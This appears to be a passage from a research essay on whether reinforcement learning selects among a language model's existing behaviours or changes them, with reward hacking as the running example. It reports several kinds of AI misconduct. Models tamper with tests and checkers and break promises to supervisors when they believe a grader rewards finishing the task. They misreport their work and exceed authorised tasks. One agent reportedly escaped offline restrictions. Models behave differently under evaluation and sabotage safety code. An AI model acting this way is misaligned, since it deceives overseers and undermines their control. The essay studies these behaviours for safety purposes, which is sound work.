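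Training methods for language models don't correspond exactly to either column. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) connects the replicator equation to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training method. In that paper's continuous-time version, PPO follows the equation if the trainer's estimates of each action's value are exact. Real training takes finite steps and works from samples, so the table can illustrate the direction of change but not the number of steps required.

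#### Actions that start at zero

Selection can make an action more common only if the action already occurs, because selection multiplies the action's current share, and a share of zero stays at zero.

A language model rarely meets this condition exactly, because the softmax gives every possible text a nonzero probability. If tampering started at one in a million instead of one in fifty, it would overtake honest attempts after seven steps of the exponential rule instead of two. But the rule assumes that the trainer knows the reward of every action. In practice, the grader scores only the attempts the model makes. A model that tampers once in a million attempts has about a 1 percent chance of tampering at least once in 10,000 attempts, and if it never does, the update has no tampering to reinforce.

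At a tampering rate of 2 percent, a batch of ten attempts has about an 82 percent chance of containing no tampering. Two training runs that start from the same base model can therefore develop differently if only one happens to sample tampering early.

### What a neural network adds

In the table, each action has its own number, and changing one affects the others only because the shares must add up to 100 percent. A neural network uses the same weights for every attempt at every task, so an update that makes one attempt more probable also changes the probabilities of attempts the model has never made, on tasks it has not seen. Training can teach the model to program better because a repair that passes on one task makes similar repairs more likely on others, and tampering can spread in the same way.

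Attempts can be grouped by how they begin. Suppose the first step shifts the shares exactly as in the table, but one in ten attempts that begin as honest repairs now ends with an edit to an awkward test, whereas none did before. The shift in shares still adds 14.7 percentage points of tampering. The change within the honest group adds another 0.79 × 10 = 7.9 points, which brings the total to about 25 percent instead of 17. Those 7.9 points are the second term of the Price equation, which was zero in the table.

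The split depends on how finely one groups the attempts. If every complete text forms its own group, nothing inside a group can change, because a given text either edits a test or doesn't. The second term is then zero for a neural network too, and all the extra tampering appears as a shift in shares. But with this grouping, a text may become more common because it resembles another text that earned a high reward, even if it didn't earn one itself.

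In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the evolutionary biologist Frank (2025) groups the terms differently again. He starts with a population of parameter vectors (complete sets of weights) in which the better ones become more common. The first Price term is then the product of a "force", the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, and a "metric", which measures how much the parameters vary in each direction. When the population shrinks toward a single set of weights, the same product remains, but the slope is now an ordinary gradient and the metric is a rule for scaling the step. The second term includes momentum, the tendency of some training methods to keep moving in the direction of earlier steps.

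Frank's law puts an ordinary gradient step in the term that describes selection in a population, even though only one set of weights exists. He presents the law as a way to write down change, not as an empirical hypothesis. It can show that learning and natural selection have the same mathematical form, but deciding whether a particular model underwent selection requires identifying the candidates.

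#### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which the candidate behaviors were known. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each of 375 multiple-choice science questions. They then trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters and begin each answer with the character's name. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, while Bob does the opposite. After this training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label.

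The model then underwent reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A, with a reward for correct answers and none for using a particular name. It soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions. Training on B questions instead produced the reverse. The results were similar for three other models, including one with 27 billion weights, and in a version where one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese.

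Reinforcement learning included no B questions, so a table with a separate row for each question and label would have kept its answers on B. The model collapsed on B because the weights that favored Alice on A also favored her on B. This was a large change in conduct, but the questions were the same under both labels, so the model had hardly forgotten the science. Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result as selection between two ways of answering that the model already had.

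The experiment shows only that this can happen. The researchers put Alice and Bob into the model themselves and say they do not expect natural failures to look much like their examples. In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which ways of behaving the model contains, and further training may change them as well as how often each appears.

### Selection among checkpoints, runs and releases

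Reinforcement learning selects among attempts, but developers also select among whole models. During training they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and later choose one to keep. They may also do several training runs and abandon some. They then decide which of the finished models to release. Selecting among attempts changes the weights, whereas selecting among models leaves each one unchanged and only determines which one people use.

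Choosing among checkpoints can favor tampering or work against it, depending on the measure used. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint after each step in the first tampering table. The last checkpoint has the highest reward, but it tampers in 92 percent of its attempts. If the developer instead uses hidden tests that the model can't edit, the best checkpoint is the one saved after the first step, which repairs 40 percent of the functions. That checkpoint is a much better choice, but it still tampers in 17 percent of its attempts, compared with 2 percent for the base model.

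Suppose the developer has a second run in which the model never happened to tamper. After two steps under the same rule, that model would make an honest attempt 99 percent of the time and earn an average reward of 0.50. The run with tampering has an average reward of 0.80 after two steps, so a developer who compares rewards will keep it. The honest run would do better on hidden tests, because it repairs 50 percent of the functions and the run with tampering repairs 19 percent.

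According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI agent in training on September 20, 2026 got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI discards the weights from such a run, it is selecting among runs. If it continues from an earlier checkpoint with better restrictions, it is selecting among checkpoints and then changing the training conditions.

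#### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI made a similar choice about a finished model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and how it reported its work.

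Jain also described a trade-off. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", or slackening when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. If persistent models also tend to ignore limits, a developer who selects models for finishing hard tasks may get both traits. These reports do not show what in the training produced either one.

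Shelving GPT-6.1 kept its conduct away from the public but didn't change the model. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI may have made the new version by training GPT-6.1 further, which would have changed the rejected model, or in a separate run, which would have replaced one candidate with another. The version numbers alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

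In a safety report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the replacement performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released, on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. But the replacement was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a developer who chooses between models by test results may release one that behaves worse in use.

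A developer can also use what it learns from finished models to change which attempts earn a reward. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and lists grading during reinforcement learning among the things it improved. In the coding example, the developer could have the grader check whether the test files have changed and give tampering a reward of 0. Starting again from the original shares, tampering's share would then fall from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent after one step and 0.05 percent after two. If the check missed half of the edits, tampering would earn 0.5 on average, the same as an honest attempt, and its share would rise to almost 3 percent as giving up disappeared.

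## Which route reinforcement learning resembles

A model in training resembles both versions of the sales office in some ways. The table compares it with each workforce on six points.

| | Employees under selection | Employees under behavioral change | A model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of entry | People choose the job, and the employer chooses among them | The staff are already there | The model doesn't choose its training, and its attempts come from random sampling |
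| Exit | Honest people resign or lose their jobs | Nobody needs to leave | Low-scoring attempts become rarer, but the network stays |
| Foresight of the reward | Applicants may expect to profit from cheating, but a sales target can favor forgers who never thought about it | Calculation requires it, but habit doesn't | The update doesn't require it, though a capable model may have it |
| What was there at the start | Some applicants or staff must already be willing to cheat | Everyone may have been honest | Training can reinforce only what the model does at least once |
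| After the reward ends | Cheating continues until the cheats leave | Calculating people stop, but habits may last | The weights stay the same until further training changes them |
| Spread to other settings | Cheats take their willingness to cheat with them | Calculating people cheat only where it pays, but habits may follow them | An update on one task can change conduct on others |

The model is like the staff who stayed when it comes to entry and exit, but its foresight and the role of what was there at the start are closer to those of a workforce whose mix is changing. Its behavior persists after the reward ends, which fits either selection or habit.

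### The case for selection

Training can reinforce tampering only after the model has tampered in some attempt. The size of the update then depends on the score, not on why the model edited the test, so a model that changed a test by mistake would get the same reinforcement as one that set out to cheat.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) argues that people should think of reinforcement learning as selection rather than as an incentive, because the training program uses the reward to adjust the weights and the model never receives it. The usual comparison is with a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting and learns to sit for biscuits. Ringer instead imagines asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit.

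Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it elsewhere, the program still ran right. This is easier to explain if training favored any rule that scored well than if the program had been working to get the coin, because "go right" and "go to the coin" had always earned the same reward.

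### The case for behavioral change

The breeding comparison breaks down because the updates don't choose among 100 dogs. They change a single network, which no rival applies to replace.

Each update also changes the current weights only slightly. A commenter on Ringer's post points out that training might be unable to reach a model with some particular goal, even if that model would earn a very high reward, because all the models close to the current one score badly. An employer, by contrast, can hire someone quite unlike its existing staff. But natural selection has a limit similar to training's, so the comment is a better argument against comparing training with hiring than against comparing it with selection in general.

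A stronger reason to favor behavioral change is that all of a model's behaviors share the same weights. If a company replaces one honest salesperson with a forger, the others may go on as before. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, by contrast, rewarding answers under one label also changed the answers under the other. That resembles a person changing their general outlook more than a company replacing an employee.

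Training can also alter the behaviors it selects. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. This resembles hiring someone from a pool of applicants and then changing that person.

### Selection within one agent

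In *Selection by Consequences*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner (1981) described operant conditioning, a process that combines selection and behavioral change. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an individual's behavior make that behavior more likely. Skinner placed it between two other levels of selection, natural selection, which acts on species, and a third kind that acts on the practices of cultures. Unlike a species' traits, which pass to a new generation, a reinforced behavior is "transmitted" only in the sense that the individual goes on doing it, without anyone joining or leaving.

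A model in training resembles both routes. The network persists, as under behavioral change, while its behaviors become more or less common according to their results, as under selection. Skinner allowed that selection by consequences could occur in machines made by living things.

His account also explains how training can produce behavior that was absent at the start. A trainer can reinforce a series of small variations, each a little closer to a complex behavior the individual has never shown. Each variation has to occur before a reward can strengthen it. A coding model, for example, might begin by correcting a test that really is wrong. If that is rewarded, the model may do it more often and sometimes loosen a test that is merely strict, and later it may rewrite good tests.

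#### An employee who foresees a bonus

Skinner wrote that "only past consequences figure in selection." A species has eyes because earlier members that saw better were more likely to pass the trait on, not so that its members can see better. Likewise, he argued, a behavior occurs because similar results strengthened it before, not for the sake of the results it produces now.

The salesperson in the lying-cost model, by contrast, can read on Friday that a commission begins on Monday and forge a contract on Monday morning, before forgery has ever earned her anything. A coding model with no information about its reward doesn't respond this way. If the developer doubled the reward for tampering, the model's behavior wouldn't change until it tampered and an update followed.

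Skinner would have objected to this contrast, because he explained human behavior by past consequences too. He noted that by taking advice and following rules, people can benefit from what others have learned. On that view, the salesperson responds to the announcement because acting on such announcements has been rewarded before. This may be right, but in practice the announcement still changes her behavior immediately, whereas the uninformed model changes only after it has acted and the trainer has scored the result.

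Of the three answers, Skinner's therefore best describes how training works, though it leaves open what is being selected. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, suggest that training selects "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence its actions and gain influence when those actions earn a reward. One pattern might be to edit any test that fails, and another might be to work out what the grader checks and then satisfy those checks. Both can produce the same edit, but only the second resembles the salesperson who foresees her commission.

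### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning would not usually produce the second pattern. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing it without the reward. He imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The computations active at that moment concern trash, so the reward strengthens them. The AI may later discover what the button does, but by then it has a history of pursuing clean floors, not button presses. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to care about the button instead of the trash.

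Turner argues that selecting models for high reward need not produce models that aim for high reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures whose main aim is to pass on their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that head for red objects just as strongly as agents that seek reward.

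Turner's argument covers policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner also acknowledged that he had not analyzed training that starts from a language model, which is the more serious gap for today's systems. Reward could not strengthen thoughts about the button in his trash-collecting AI, because it had none, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before its first attempt.

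#### Models that reason about the grader

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that a model that understands its training process could exploit flaws in it. The model might behave as intended most of the time and cheat only where it predicts that supervisors won't notice. If they penalize the cheating they catch, the model could learn to cheat more subtly, just as audits can leave a company with forgers who are good at hiding their forgeries.

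They also cite an experiment with digital organisms, which are programs that evolve inside a computer. The organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behavior while researchers were evaluating them and resume it afterward. Such simple programs presumably had no foresight, so behavior that looks calculated does not by itself show that a model is thinking about its grader.

Written reasoning provides more direct evidence. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, as reinforcement learning continued, its o3 model and newer ones reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen. The increase appeared in games and in tests of ability and alignment. However, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show this. Even clear reasoning about a grader may have little influence on what the model finally does.

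Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, tested that influence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They took checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning that had received no safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and received a task that it could finish only with that tool.

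| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that broke promises purely out of habit should have behaved about the same in both cases. The later checkpoint behaved more like the salesperson who reads about a new commission, because changing what it believed would be rewarded was enough to change its behavior. Before it was given any documents, it already broke the promise about as often as in the 87 percent condition, so the large shift came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty.

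The researchers' coding tests are evidence against the possibility that the later checkpoint simply absorbed the documents better. Those tests also set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leaders. The models' responses to those conflicts changed comparatively little over training, while the grader's influence tended to grow, though the strength of that trend varied from test to test.

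The experiment does not show that the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pursues approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Turner's stricter definition requires a model to give up the task for the reward, and one transcript comes close to meeting it. A user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers say they picked such transcripts as illustrations, so this one can't be used to estimate how often the behavior occurs.

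Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model could do this out of narrow habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, may behave well as long as it believes good behavior scores best.

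Turner is therefore right that high reward in training does not imply a desire for reward, but his argument is less reassuring about models that already know what a grader is. If attempts that include accurate reasoning about the grader get more reward, training will make such reasoning more common. Selection within one agent can thus produce an agent that responds to incentives.

### Motives that earn the same reward

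Several motives can lead to the same high-scoring behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that seeks reward itself and another that scores well because it wants developers to deploy it, so that it can later pursue a long-term aim. A third has several narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing reviewers. If all three behave identically in training, differences in reward can't determine which motive develops. That may then depend on what the model learned before reinforcement learning, or on which motive is simplest for the network to represent.

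The difference affects how the model behaves in use. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a model seeking long-term power would often try to disable oversight when it had the chance, whereas one with a mix of drives would be unlikely to pursue a completely new strategy competently. The essay acknowledges that this kind of analysis leaves out how a model might change its own aims by reflecting on them, and that such reflection could matter more than the reward.

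Developers' tests before release can act as a form of exit. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model whose only goal is reward accepts and is detected, while one whose goal is deployment has a reason to refuse. If such tests are the main filter, the models that pass will include both well-behaved models and models that conceal their goals.

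#### Shaping which motives a model tries

Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should influence the motives a model tries out during training as well as its actions. Suppose a model makes the same improper edit to a test in two attempts. In one, it reasons that the test is broken and that changing it will help the user. In the other, it reasons that it has found a way to beat the grader. Both attempts earn a reward of 1, so the update strengthens the reasoning in both. If the developer's instructions make the first kind of reasoning much more common, most of the reinforcement goes to it, and the model may be less inclined to cheat elsewhere. The developer could also discard attempts that contain the second kind of reasoning, or give the model a way to report that a task is easy to exploit.

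This approach is attractive because it doesn't stop the model from earning a high reward. A developer who tries to suppress the edit itself while still rewarding it is working against the update. When two motives earn the same reward, the update has no tendency to undo the developer's choice between them. Barzdukas and colleagues' result about ties suggests that the ordinary gradient would even make the more common motive's lead larger.

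That advantage disappears if the motives do not earn the same reward. A model that thinks about the grader may find more ways to exploit it, and training will then favor that kind of thinking. The model may also learn to describe its intentions favorably without the description affecting what it does. Similarly, an employee can learn to call a forged contract a "provisional sale" and keep forging contracts. The proposal therefore depends on whether the stated motive helps produce the behavior, which only experiments can settle.

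*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) suggests a different remedy, giving a model some of what it wants when that takes few resources. If a model wants a high score from a grader, developers could grant it one as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. This makes sense only for a model that anticipates the score. It would not stop a model that edits tests out of habit, just as a guaranteed bonus might satisfy a calculating salesperson but not stop one who forges without thinking.

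### Removing the reward

If a developer stops training a model that tampers, its weights stay as they are. Under either kind of selection, the tampering should then continue on similar tasks, just as forgery continues in an office that withdraws the commission but keeps its forgers. Skinner similarly argued that people act as they do because past rewards have changed them, not because they consult a record of those rewards. But an animal keeps learning, so a behavior that is no longer rewarded tends to fade, whereas a model can't unlearn tampering this way once its weights stop changing.

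A calculating model could stop at once if it believed nobody was grading it, but it might also carry on. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model guided by a grader's approval has nothing definite to aim for when there is no grader. Mallen and Shlegeris think such a model would quite likely act as though it might still be in training.

The developer could instead continue training and give tampering a reward of 0. All the answers predict that tampering will then decline on the training tasks if the grader detects it, but they differ about other tasks. If the model had a general habit of editing tests, the decline should spread to similar work, but if it was pursuing approval, it may learn only that this grader checks the test files and keep tampering where it expects no check.

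### Filtering the starting behavior

If reinforcement learning only selects among existing behaviors, a developer can prevent tampering by removing it from the base model before training, which works as long as the model never tries it. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without certain hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. If a trace of tampering remains, filtering only delays the problem, as in the earlier example, where tampering started at one in a million.

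The behavioral-change account predicts weaker protection, because updates to shared weights can create new behavior. Skinner's account predicts the same if a series of small, rewarded steps leads back to tampering. A model that reasons about its grader could also work out the hack itself, so the developer would have to filter out that reasoning as well as the edits.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to estimate how well that might work. It divides attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on skills specific to the task. If *p* is the share that reason about reward, *R* their average reward and *L* the average reward of the others, then

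expected reward = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

When *R* is larger than *L*, training increases *p*. But *L* also rises with practice, and on a single kind of task it may catch up with *R* while *p* is still tiny. Training on many kinds of task changes this if reasoning about reward carries over between them and the specific skills do not. Practice on each task then helps raise *p* on all of them, while *L* has to rise separately on each one.

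In this calculation, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it takes over. Filtering could therefore protect a model trained on a few kinds of task but fail for one trained on thousands. The essay describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic, including the neat division of attempts into two kinds. It proposes testing them on small models in which researchers can set the starting share.

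## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can test some of these predictions on language models because a model, unlike a sales office, can repeat the same task hundreds of times before and after training. The best-known experiments measure skill at mathematics and programming, so they are evidence about rule-breaking only by analogy, but others count how often models cheat.

### Skills the model already had

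Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on math, programming and image problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A large *k* can therefore reveal skills that a model has but rarely uses.

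The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

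Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems that one base model could solve in a set of school math questions and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. They conclude that current training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. If so, nearly all of the gain would fall in the first term of the Price equation, the shift in shares.

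Later studies complicate this conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some unsolved ones solvable. A larger number became unsolvable, so the total fell despite the gain. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning that began directly from an early checkpoint raised the model's success rate both in one attempt and in 32. When the model had first imitated correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning slightly reduced the share it could solve in 32 attempts.

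In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point to one reason why ordinary training adds little. If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt earns the average reward, so all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When Cai and colleagues added a few worked solutions from a stronger model, for 20 hard problems in each of three rounds, the share rose 9.8 points above the base models'. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

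None of these studies can prove that a skill was absent at the start. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some skills that look new may have been present but too rare to observe.

### Counting cheating before and after training

Cheating may require less skill than mathematics. A model may be unable to write a hard proof, but it can usually edit a test, so training may mainly change how often it cheats in ways it already could. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates ability from inclination by comparing models that researchers asked to look for exploits with models they did not ask. Training on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. The few exceptions included one kind of exploit that two models found only after the training.

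In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on coding tasks with loopholes. They then tested it on other coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model can pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on one set of these tasks and only slightly on another. Because the model already cheated in 3 percent of cases, selection among existing behaviors could account for the increase, though the two rates alone are not enough to rule out a change in the behaviors themselves.

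The most informative experiment varies the starting behavior. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a puzzle that required combining numbers arithmetically to reach a target, along with the program that checks the answer. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could alter the puzzle or the checker. Training rewarded any answer that passed the check, while a separate calculation that did not affect the reward showed whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

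Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and first trained them to imitate about 15,600 answers written by o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Fewer than 200 of these answers, about 1.2 percent, were cheats. The models still hardly ever cheated after the imitation stage, but reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate above 96 percent in two of them. The rate stayed near zero in one model and below 20 percent in two others.

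The cheats came from o4-mini itself, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues followed common practice and kept every answer that passed the check. Like the target in the example of the 100 salespeople, this filter removed honest failures and kept successful cheats.

Removing the cheats from the examples kept cheating near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models whose cheating rate had passed 96 percent. The model also solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy the researchers tried. This is good evidence, at least in this model, that reinforcement learning selects from behaviors the model already has. But two other models learned to cheat without imitating any of these examples, so a developer can't rely on filtering one set of examples.

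The share of cheats in the examples also mattered. Khalifa and colleagues gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each and varied that share from 5 to 20 percent. In one model, cheating eventually reached about 80 percent whatever the share, and a higher share only made it start sooner. The replicator equation predicts this when cheating earns more than honest work. In the other two models, cheating leveled off at a lower rate when the examples contained fewer cheats. The replicator equation does not predict this, although the ordinary gradient might produce it if honest attempts passed almost as often as cheats.

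### Tracing cheating to its source

We cannot tell from a finished model's cheating rate how the cheating began. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96 percent of the puzzles and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 61 percent, when each gave its most probable answer. The 7B model had needed another model's examples to learn to cheat, while the 3B model had learned through reinforcement learning alone. Someone who tested only the finished models might blame the reward for the cheating in both.

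The model that had imitated o4-mini almost always cheated by disabling the check, while the other changed the target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the examples taught a particular method as well as a willingness to cheat. The method may therefore be a clue to where the cheating came from, but only an investigator with access to the examples could use it.

Cheating can also appear without any change in the weights. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that the public models gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini exploited flaws in their tasks after repeatedly reflecting on their earlier attempts within a conversation. A test that allows several rounds of reflection may therefore reveal cheating that a single-attempt test misses. If a developer uses a single-attempt test before training and a test with several rounds of reflection afterward, the difference will look like an effect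 of training.

### How an update reaches cheating through shared weights

A network's actions share weights, so how fast cheating grows depends on more than how common each action is and how it is rewarded. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines this with a simplified policy that always starts with the same rate of accepted answers and the same proportion of cheats among them. Changing only how the rejected answers resembled the others changed whether and when cheating took hold. An update that makes a rejected answer less likely can also reduce cheating or help it grow, depending on which features the rejected answer and the cheats have in common. Two models with the same initial cheating rate may therefore develop differently even if they receive the same rewards.

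*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when cheating will appear without doing the full training run. It models a training update with one term that amplifies or suppresses existing tendencies and another that adds new changes. The model therefore allows for both selection and behavioral change, but the paper assumes both terms and does not show how much each contributes.

Measurements of the weights are also suggestive. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on math problems, with a loophole in some runs and not in others. For each part of the network, they found the main direction in which the weights had moved from their starting values by step 20 and by step 80. They compared the two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the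 directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

In the clean run, the average cosine similarity was around 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. In the run that learned to cheat, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers. Training therefore changed direction more in the run that learned to cheat.

Selection could also cause this turn, so it doesn't establish that training created a new behavior. In the earlier tampering example, the first step made honest attempts more common and later steps replaced them with tampering. A network might move in one direction while honest attempts are increasing and in another once tampering replaces them, and Deng and colleagues' comparison would show that change as a turn.

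They also restricted the direction of the weight updates. After a short period of clean training, they allowed later updates only along the main directions in which the weights had already moved. The model's score without the loophole eventually fell to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning, but with the restriction it was still above 0.5 after two passes through the training problems. This suggests that cheating depended at least partly on changes outside those directions. But the study is preliminary and covers one small model, and the restriction could have delayed cheating simply by slowing all learning.

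### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model that cheats only on tasks where cheating was rewarded has learned something much narrower than general dishonesty. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to harmful behavior in other situations.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about certain cheats, either in the prompt or through training on invented documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks, where the cheats worked. According to Khalifa and colleagues, models that learned to cheat went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety-related code and pretend to share their developers' aims.

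The UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used programming problems with three loopholes and gave some models information about them through roughly 70,000 invented documents. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. The control is needed because further training might change a model's behavior even if the model never learns to cheat.

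All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the loopholes, even with a request not to use them. After training on documents alone, only two did. Wider misconduct was much less consistent. One run of Olmo 7B had one of the highest scores, misbehaving in an average of 12.8 percent of cases across six tests. Most of that came from a single test, Frame Colleague, which the model failed 65 percent of the time, contributing 65/6 = 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Olmo 7B's control had also drifted slightly toward misconduct, so the increase was not clearly due to cheating. Olmo 32B, however, scored significantly worse than its control.

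The documents may also have had an effect of their own. They raised misconduct in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its models. In later runs that used both the documents and the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B, one of these two models, learned to cheat but ended with a significantly lower misconduct score. Golechha and colleagues therefore confirm that models can learn to cheat in this setup, but they do not confirm that this usually leads to broad misconduct.

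Khursheed and colleagues found that cheating spread even less to other misbehavior. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero in gpt-oss-20b and in versions of it that had first learned a set of written rules. One of those versions lied more after training on the tasks with loopholes, but it also lied more after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks without deliberate loopholes. Without this control, a researcher might have blamed the cheating for an increase in lying that reinforcement learning on code can cause by itself.

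Cheating spreads more readily to other kinds of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues tested their puzzle-trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

| Model | Before any of the training | After imitation and reinforcement learning on puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

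On the puzzles, models mostly cheated by altering the checker or the problem, while on HumanEval they wrote programs that returned the answers the visible tests expected. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit tests. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but both settings involve code, and the study relied on another AI model to identify the cheats on HumanEval. That model's judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

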